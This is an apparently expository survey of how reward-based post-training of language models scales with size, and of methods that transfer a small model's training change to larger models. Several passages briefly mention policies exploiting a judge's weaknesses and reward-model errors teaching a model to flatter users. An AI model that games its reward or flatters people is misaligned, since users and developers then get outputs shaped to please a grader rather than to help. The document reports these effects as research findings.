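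### Anthropic's assistants in 2022

The best-known early results across model sizes come from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each started as a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt always contained sample conversations with a good assistant. The researchers trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies, then used those reward models to train the assistants with PPO.

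In conversation, the gain was about the same at every model size. Crowdworkers' choices gave each model an Elo score, a rating in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Plotted against model size, the scores of the trained assistants and the starting models formed roughly parallel lines. When the same 52-billion-parameter reward model was used to train and test every assistant, the reward also rose at a similar rate for small and large models, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

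The effect of reward training on other abilities did depend on model size. Bai and colleagues averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. When the prompt contained no worked examples, reward training lowered the average for small models and raised it for those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. They called the loss an "alignment tax" and the improvement an "alignment bonus". With worked examples in the prompt, the large models did about as well as before reward training.

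Bai and colleagues found the same split between small and large models in programming. They took models already trained on Python code and gave them the usual reward training for conversation, which included hardly any code. This made the small models worse at programming and the large ones better. However, the 52-billion-parameter code model did slightly better with a suitable prompt and no reward training than it did with reward training. The gain may therefore come mostly from following the prompt more closely, which worked examples can also bring about.

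The small models' drop in performance after training may have less to do with their size than with the data. Almost all the comparisons were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on few replies like those of the small assistants. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the drop, and they also found the small models harder to train stably. They warn that research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Their assistants had no separate supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage on human demonstrations, so the study doesn't show whether imitation would have had the same effects.

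### Larger models with the same reward model

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest evidence that the gain shrinks as models grow. The study started from GLM models trained with SFT and used a fixed reward model to train policies of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. The reward model had learned from human preferences for chat and from right-or-wrong labels on answers for mathematics and programming. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three tests of mathematics, programming and science fell from 4.4 percentage points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

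Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model add noise to the training. Results for their smallest policy support the idea that reward quality matters. That policy averaged 32.3% on the three tests after SFT. PPO with four samples per prompt raised the average to 35.2% with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 36.8% with a 32-billion-parameter one. A stronger policy probably makes fewer obvious mistakes, so more of its training depends on distinctions that the reward model gets wrong.

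A reward model too small for the policy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gain also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. The 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT also clearly beat SFT with a reward model of no more than 6 billion parameters. The larger GLM policies presumably started with higher scores too, so the problems they had left to gain on were fewer and harder.

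The decline also applies only to reasoning tasks. Hou and colleagues tested their 9-billion-parameter policy on AlignBench, a set of Chinese chat requests, and it did clearly better when trained with the smaller reward model. They suggest that the larger one had overfitted the noise in human preferences. They did not report how the gain in chat changed with the size of the policy.

Studies also disagree about how strong the reward model has to be for chat. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used the same training recipe with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest produced the best style-corrected scores on ArenaHard, the set of difficult user requests. The 7-billion-parameter model raised scores largely by making replies longer. But *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and found that smaller reward models worked as well on ArenaHard as one with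 8 billion parameters. A small policy may not need as strong a reward model, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish that.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short stories, using a frozen copy of each model as its judge, so larger models had larger judges. The model wrote eight stories for a prompt, and the copy compared them in pairs on a criterion such as plot. A story's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Every 100 steps, training added another criterion so that the model couldn't keep exploiting the same one.

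In this study, the gain rose with model size. The trained model beat its starting version 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. Most of the rise came by 4 billion parameters, where the trained model won 73.9% of its comparisons on the study's main fiction test. Professional annotators also preferred this model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 76.4%, more than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size was not the only influence.

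Motwani and colleagues expected larger models to benefit more because judging a story is easier than writing one, and larger models make better use of that difference. To test this, they had untrained models pick the best of several of their own stories. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more from this than the 4-billion-parameter one, for every number of stories they tried. But the policy and its judge were always the same size, so the training results can't show whether the larger policy or the larger judge produced the larger gain.

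Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to train story-writing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the training judge at 4 billion. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit users' votes, rated the results. When the training judge gave its verdict directly, the best rating during training was 1013 for the smallest model, 1488 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1736 for the largest.

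These are the highest ratings each policy reached, not its gains, so differences in starting ability could explain why the ratings differ. Given the 248-point gap between the two larger policies, the higher-rated one would be expected to win about 81% of the time. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, which used a different judge, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model already beat the untrained 4-billion-parameter one about 88% of the time.

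High ratings didn't always mean varied writing. When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, the highest-rated version opened 94% of its stories with the same line.

When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the larger policies' ratings began to fall sooner. The two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster. If so, comparing all sizes after the same number of steps could understate how useful reward training is for large models when it is stopped earlier.

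### Gains when a program checks the answer

An automatic check of a mathematical answer doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves, so it removes one possible reason for a shrinking gain. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used such a check to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, repeating each run three times, and measured the share of 500 new problems that each model failed.

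The results closely followed this rule:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*L* is the share of problems failed, *N* is the model's size and *X* is the amount of training, measured in compute or data. *E* sets the overall level of failures for each size. The learning efficiency *k* sets how quickly failures fall with more training. If *k* is 0.1, ten times as much training multiplies the share of failures by 10<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 0.79.

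Larger models had a higher *k*, but with diminishing returns. The formula gives a model of size *N*₀ half the maximum efficiency, one twice that size two thirds, and one four times that size 80%. In the experiments, efficiency increased little beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because each of its steps used less compute, so it could take more of them. Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters followed a rule of the same form.

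A higher *k* doesn't guarantee a larger gain in percentage points. Suppose a small model fails 80% of problems and has a *k* of 0.05, while a large one fails 40% and has a *k* of 0.1. Ten times as much training cuts the small model's failure rate to about 71% and the large one's to about 32%. The large model learns twice as efficiently by this measure but gains slightly less, 8.2 points against 8.7. Much of the apparent conflict with Hou and colleagues could therefore come from the choice of measure. There is no obvious ceiling effect here, since even the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model solved only about 59% of the new problems.

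The improvement was also mostly limited to mathematics. Tan and colleagues found only marginal gains in programming and science, and the larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles, so a gain that holds across model sizes on the training task may not extend to other tasks.

Small models can also improve little early in training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared agents of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under four reward designs. The largest learned fastest, trained most steadily and scored highest under all four. The smallest hardly improved at first when rewarded only for completing the whole task, probably because it succeeded too rarely to learn much, like the 5% model in the table.

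### Size or pre-training

Tan and colleagues used finished models, so they couldn't vary the pre-training separately from size. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, built their own models to do that. They pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50 billion tokens. They trained a third model, also with 1 billion parameters, on those tokens plus 10 billion more, mostly mathematics and reasoning. They saved versions of each model during pre-training and applied GRPO directly to them until the scores stopped improving.

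On MATH, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 1-billion one both before and after RL, but its gain from RL was no larger. The extra mathematical text increased the gain substantially. It also allowed RL on the 1-billion-parameter model to match imitation (SFT) on MATH, whereas RL without that text did worse than SFT.

This result conflicts with Tan and colleagues' findings less than it seems to. A model that rises from 20% to 30% gains as many points as one that rises from 10% to 20%, but it removes a slightly larger share of its failures. The studies also measured different things, since Bansal and colleagues looked at the final gain and Tan and colleagues at the speed of learning. Finally, both of the model sizes trained on the same 50 billion tokens, so the larger model had only 12.5 tokens per parameter, against 50 for the smaller one. With more pre-training, the larger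 model might have benefited more from its size.

Bansal and colleagues' small model also avoided the loss of other abilities that Bai and colleagues had seen in theirs. RL on mathematics left its scores on six general tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. The two studies used very different rewards and tasks, but the result shows that a small model can keep its other abilities under reward training.

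Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied size and pre-training together. To make this affordable, they trained small models on chess. The models learned from records of human games, then from SFT on written-out lines of play, and finally from GRPO on puzzles, with a reward only for finding every correct move. The team pre-trained ten sizes from 5 million to 1 billion parameters and ran RL on four of them, from 20 to 680 million. In 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt approximately followed

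$$R = f(L_{\text{pre}}) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

*L*<sub>pre</sub> is the model's loss on new human games after pre-training, *T* is the number of pre-training tokens and *C* is the amount of compute used for RL. *f* gives the expected score when *C* equals a fixed amount, *C*<sub>ref</sub>. The slope *g* is the improvement in score from using ten times as much RL compute, so a *g* of 0.08 means a gain of 8 points.

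The slope depended more on the amount of pre-training data than on model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84, and for a given number of tokens, larger models improved only slightly faster. Quadrupling a model's size without adding data should therefore increase its gain only a little, which is close to what Bansal and colleagues found. The final score after RL was even more predictable than the slope. Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value, depending on the amount of RL compute.

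The strongest models already scored close to the maximum on the easier puzzles, so their measured slopes came out too small. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted the rule only to puzzles of intermediate difficulty, and they don't expect it to hold once a model nears the maximum score.

The result also depended on whether the models had one attempt or 16 at each puzzle. RL kept increasing the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt. The share solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose sharply at first for the 20-million-parameter model, but stayed nearly flat for the larger ones and sometimes fell slightly. For the larger models, more pre-training often improved this second measure more than RL did.

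Chess is a much narrower task than language, so Shen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a language model trained on mathematical text. Versions with more pre-training again reached higher scores and improved faster under RL. All of them had 1 billion parameters, so the result supports the effect of pre-training data but doesn't test the effect of model size.

### The missing comparison with imitation

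The experiments on mathematics and chess suggest that a larger model gains more from a reward mainly when it also has the relevant knowledge. It is uncertain whether this applies to conversation. A customer-support model needs information about the shop's procedures, but it also has to infer what a customer wants, and no program can check whether that inference is right. Only Bai and colleagues measured the gain in open conversation across a wide range of sizes, and their models date from 2022. Story writing is closer to chat than mathematics is, but it produces a single long text and doesn't involve responding to a user.

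These gains also don't usually show how much better a reward works than imitation at each size. Tan and colleagues compared RL only with the untrained models, and Motwani and colleagues compared their story writers with finished chat models. Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues started RL after SFT, so their gains are what RL added to imitation. But using the same extra compute for more SFT might also have improved the models, and how much could depend on the model.

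Sodhi and colleagues ran their dialogue experiment on two models. For the larger one, training with the reward had a bigger lead over plain SFT but a smaller lead over additional SFT on the same replies.

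## Carrying a small model's training over to a larger one

Reward-guided training takes more compute as models grow, partly because the model has to write the replies it learns from. A developer with several models could train only the smallest and transfer the result to the others. Several methods measure how training changed the small model's probabilities and apply only that change to the larger model, because copying the small model's replies would also pass on its weaknesses.

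### The change as a ratio

Suppose the support chat has only two possible replies, the good reply A and the bad reply B. Before reward-guided training, a small model gives each a probability of 0.5. Afterwards, it gives A 0.8 and B 0.2, so training has multiplied A's probability by 1.6 and B's by 0.4. A larger model without this training gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. Multiplying these by the same ratios gives 0.64 and 0.24. Dividing both by their sum, 0.88, gives the larger model's new probabilities, about 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B.

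The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty explains why this works. Write π<sub>S</sub> for the small model before training and π<sub>S</sub>\* for the best policy it can reach with reward *r* and penalty weight β. Then

$$\frac{\pi_S^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_S(x)}$$

The larger model π<sub>L</sub>, trained with the same reward and the same β, would end at

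$$\pi_L^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_L(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_L(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_S^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

As in DPO, *Z*<sub>S</sub> drops out because it is the same for every reply to a prompt. Here both policies already exist, and their ratio gives back the reward.

In practice, training stops short of the best policy and often has no KL penalty. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is still the exact optimum for some reward when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is set to 1. That reward is the logarithm of the fine-tuned model's probability for a reply divided by the original model's. It may differ from the reward the developers used, because it includes every side effect of the training.

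In the example, copying the small model would have worked slightly better, giving A a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.73. Multiplying by the ratios works better when the larger model is already ahead. If it had started with 0.90 on A, copying would have lowered this to 0.80, and multiplying by the ratios would have raised it to 0.97.

### Applying the change while generating text

The first methods of this kind left the larger model's parameters alone. Mitchell and colleagues' method, emulated fine-tuning, runs three models side by side and combines their logits for each next token:

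$$z = z_L + \alpha\,(z_S^{\text{after}} - z_S^{\text{before}})$$

When α = 1, this is the multiplication from the example. It is only an approximation for whole replies, because the rescaling of probabilities at each token doesn't depend on how the rest of the reply might go.

Mitchell and colleagues tested single-turn chat with three families of models, using GPT-4 as the judge. Adding the change that chat training made to a small model to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large chat models, and a smaller part of the gap in helpfulness. Adding a large model's change to a small base model improved helpfulness more. This fits the idea behind LIMA, that most knowledge comes from pre-training.

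Liu, Han and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI used the same formula for proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024). They took the difference between the chat and base versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and applied it to the 70-billion-parameter base model. The table shows, in per cent, the win rate against an older OpenAI model on open-ended requests, accuracy on school mathematics problems, and the share of answers to misleading questions that were both true and informative.

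| Model | Open-ended requests | School mathematics | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 81.3 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 53.9 |
| 70B base with the 7B change | 88.0 | 32.0 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over five measures, and 91% of the gap for the 13B models. These figures overstate the method's benefit because the base models could hardly answer requests. The 7B chat model alone closes about three quarters of the 70B gap. Proxy-tuning the 70B base model closes 70% of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models on open-ended requests, but only 31% in mathematics.

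These results are for chat, but they don't isolate the effect of the reward. The Llama 2 chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, so their ratio reflects the effects of both. The chat models in Mitchell and colleagues' other two families had only been trained to imitate chatbot conversations. A smaller experiment in their paper comes closer to doing so. They used DPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then blended the two changes in different proportions during generation. Applying the blend to a 70-billion-parameter base model gave a better trade-off between the two qualities than applying it to the 7-billion-parameter one.

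Running three models is also slow. Liu and colleagues found that generation took about 2.4 times as long as with an ordinary chat model at 13 billion parameters, and 1.5 times as long at 70 billion, where the two small models add relatively less work. Mitchell and colleagues recovered much of the lost speed by having the small chat model draft several tokens at a time for the full combination to check. This made generation nearly 2.5 times faster without changing the output, though all three models still have to be in memory.

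### Training the change into the larger model

A developer can avoid this overhead by training the larger model to behave like the combination. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) did this for models trained on preferences, using a fixed set of replies. Since July 2026, several groups have done it with replies that the larger model generates itself.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds on on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and training pulls its probabilities for each next token towards those of a teacher model. This corrects the student in the situations it gets into. But if the teacher is weaker than the student, it also lowers the student's performance. The paper showed this with JustRL-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL on mathematics, which scored 51.3% on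 AIME 2024. Distillation from this model lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

Their alternative, Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD), uses the small model's log-ratio as the student's reward:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_S^{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_S^{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_L(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

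In this formula, π is the student and π<sub>L</sub> is a copy of it frozen at the start of training. The best policy is π<sub>L</sub> times the ratio raised to the power 1/α, so with α = 1 training moves the student toward the same probabilities as in the example, 0.73 and 0.27. A larger α weakens the transfer. With α = 2.5, the probability of A would rise only to 0.54, compared with 0.91 for α = 0.5.

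The student writes an answer of up to 2,048 tokens. At each position, the small model's versions from before and after RL both score the student's 16 most probable next tokens. Training raises the probability of tokens that RL had made more probable in the small model and lowers the probability of those it had made less probable, giving more weight to tokens the student was likely to choose. The credit for each token depends only on RL's change to that token, not on the tokens that follow. Nobody has to check the answer, and the student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO would give it one score for the whole answer.

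α is hard to choose because the size of the log-ratio depends on how far the small model's training went. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust it during training. When the average log-ratio on the student's likely tokens is positive, they raise α by 1%, which holds the student closer to its starting point. When the average is negative, they lower α by 1%. They keep α between 0.5 and 2.5.

The table shows the results, in per cent, of transferring JustRL-1.5B's change to three students. JustRL-1.5B's own score had risen from 28.5 to 51.3 on AIME 2024 and from 24.0 to 37.5 on AIME 2025.

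| Student | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The two larger students improved even though they started ahead of the small model on both tests. Each test has 30 problems, so a gain of 6 points is about two problems, but all six comparisons showed a gain. The change from a second small model, trained on different data, also improved both students that received it.

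The Qwen3 students' likely tokens still overlapped relatively little with those of JustRL-1.5B, so the students were not simply becoming copies of it. Training on the first 2,048 tokens of an answer also changed the students' choices much later in long answers.

Later experiments confirm the advantage over copying, but it is smaller when the student starts out behind. *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.1% across seven mathematics competitions after RL.

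| Student | Before | Copying the small model | Direct-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 |

These students started at less than half the small model's score, and copying improved them greatly. Transferring only the change added another 1.4 to 4.7 points. In programming, it scored 4.4 to 6.7 points higher than copying.

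The method doesn't strictly need a reward either. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the difference between two untrained Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, to raise an 8-billion-parameter student from 17.0% to 23.0% in mathematics. Both models were worse than the student, like the pairs of weak replies in delta learning. Using the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL raised the same student to 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from what RL had changed. The student also overtook the small model, which scored 48.8% after RL.

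### Compared with RL on the larger model

Feng and colleagues compared the transfer with direct RL on R1-Distill-7B. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,500 steps, saved a version every 300 steps, and transferred each version's change to the 7-billion-parameter model. They report that the transfer gave better results than direct RL at an equal number of RL steps. The change from step 300 gave a smaller improvement than the later ones. In a second test, with Qwen3 models, RL on the 1.7-billion-parameter model followed by a transfer brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 63.5% on AIME 2025, the same score as direct RL.

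A comparison at equal steps leaves out the transfer itself, which takes up to 300 more steps. These steps take little compute, however. Raising Qwen3-1.7B to 58.3% took about four hours on eight A100 GPUs (32 GPU-hours). Feng and colleagues say another team needed 32 A100s for at least a week to get a comparable result with direct RL.

The four hours do not include the RL on the small model, which took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs in the comparison with R1-Distill-7B. Direct RL on the larger model took about 320 hours. A developer improving one model would therefore save about half the time, and only further models would take almost no extra time.

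The saving can be less than half, depending on how much RL the small model needs and how many larger models reuse it. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, tested nearly the same method and found that transferring from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one took about 15% as long as direct RL. When they include the small model's 1,200 steps of RL, they project a saving of only 15.3% if four larger models reuse it. Their figures imply that the small model's run took nearly three times as long as the direct run it was compared with, so training the small model and transferring to just one larger model would have taken far longer than training the larger model directly.

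### When the transfer fails

A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation*, give the example of a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. The ratio is 1,000, so the transfer strongly promotes a token that the small model would almost never use. They ignore increases for tokens that both versions of the small model give a negligible probability. This helped most in programming, where the larger model had performed worse than the small one without this filter.

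The same problem limits Direct-OPD. If the KL penalty is too weak, the student drifts into text that neither version of the small model would write, where the ratio is mostly noise. If it is too strong, the student can't move far enough to learn the small model's change. The best strength varied between pairs of models, and a higher average reward didn't reliably mean better answers. Training on longer answers also lowered scores in one comparison. After 40 steps, a student trained on answers of up to 6,000 tokens scored 45.6% on the two AIME tests, against 48.8% for one trained on answers of up to 2,000, even though it had moved further towards the small model's change. Feng and colleagues suggest that the ratio becomes unreliable late in an answer, where the text looks less like anything the small model would produce.

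A change can also depend on when training happened to stop. Suppose RL raises a token's log-probability by 2 in the first half of the small model's training and lowers it by 1 in the second. The total is +1, the same as if it had risen by 0.5 in each half, even though the second half partly undid the first. Hou and colleagues save an extra version of the small model halfway through training and weaken the transfer wherever the changes in the two halves disagree. This scored 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than Direct-OPD in mathematics and 1.2 to 2.7 points higher in programming. The lead in mathematics may be slightly inflated, because they used AIME 2024, one of the seven tests, to choose which version of each student to report.

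The models must share a vocabulary so that their logits refer to the same tokens. The ratio also carries over whatever the reward encouraged, whether or not the developer wanted it. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model to follow instructions, its scores kept rising while its answers became short and uniform, so they transferred an earlier version.

That danger is probably greater in chat, where a reward model's errors can teach a small model to flatter users or to say goodbye too often. Nobody has tested this properly. Feng and colleagues trained and tested only on mathematics. The other 2026 experiments add programming, science questions and instruction following, but not open conversation. The evidence for chat still comes mainly from emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning.

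Yang and colleagues also found two uses for the older approach of combining models during generation. The combined model's scores mostly tracked those of students trained with Direct-OPD, so a developer can use it to decide which version of the small model to transfer. They also generated answers with the combined model, kept the correct ones, and ran SFT on them. Over six mathematics tests, a 4-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 44.2%, compared with 41.4% with Direct-OPD. Training one student this way on mathematics, programming and instructions together took 14.8 GPU-hours, compared with 108.4 for a version of Direct-OPD, not counting RL on the small models. Once the ratio has shaped the answers, simply imitating the good ones seems to be enough, at least where a program can identify them.

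### From a large model to a small one

Developers more often do the opposite, running RL on a large model and training small ones on its answers. In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared this with running RL directly on a small model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after large-scale RL. The same model reached 72.6% when it was trained instead with only SFT, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

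The Qwen team's May 2025 report on Qwen3 made a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model. After training to imitate larger models' answers, the model scored 55.0%. RL raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from a larger model raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours. Neither report counts the large model's training in the small model's compute, which makes sense only if the developer needs the large model anyway. Both reports' scores are for mathematics. Training in the Qwen3 comparison also used only mathematics and programming questions, while about a quarter of the R1 examples covered more general requests.

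A higher-scoring source doesn't always produce better training data. Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter student on correct answers from Qwen3-14B, which scored 43.3% on three mathematics competitions, and the student reached 33.9% at best. When they trained it instead on answers it had written while guided by the 1.7-billion-parameter model's change, it reached 36.1%, although the guided student had scored only 33.0% and produced fewer correct answers. The guided answers were closer to what the student would have written anyway, which probably made them easier to learn from.

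By 2026, developers were also using distillation between models of the same size. Yu and colleagues describe how DeepSeek trained several specialist models separately, then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4, a model on the scale of a trillion parameters. Training every specialist at full size is expensive, and a developer's largest model has no larger one to learn from. Transferring a small model's change would save the most in these two situations.
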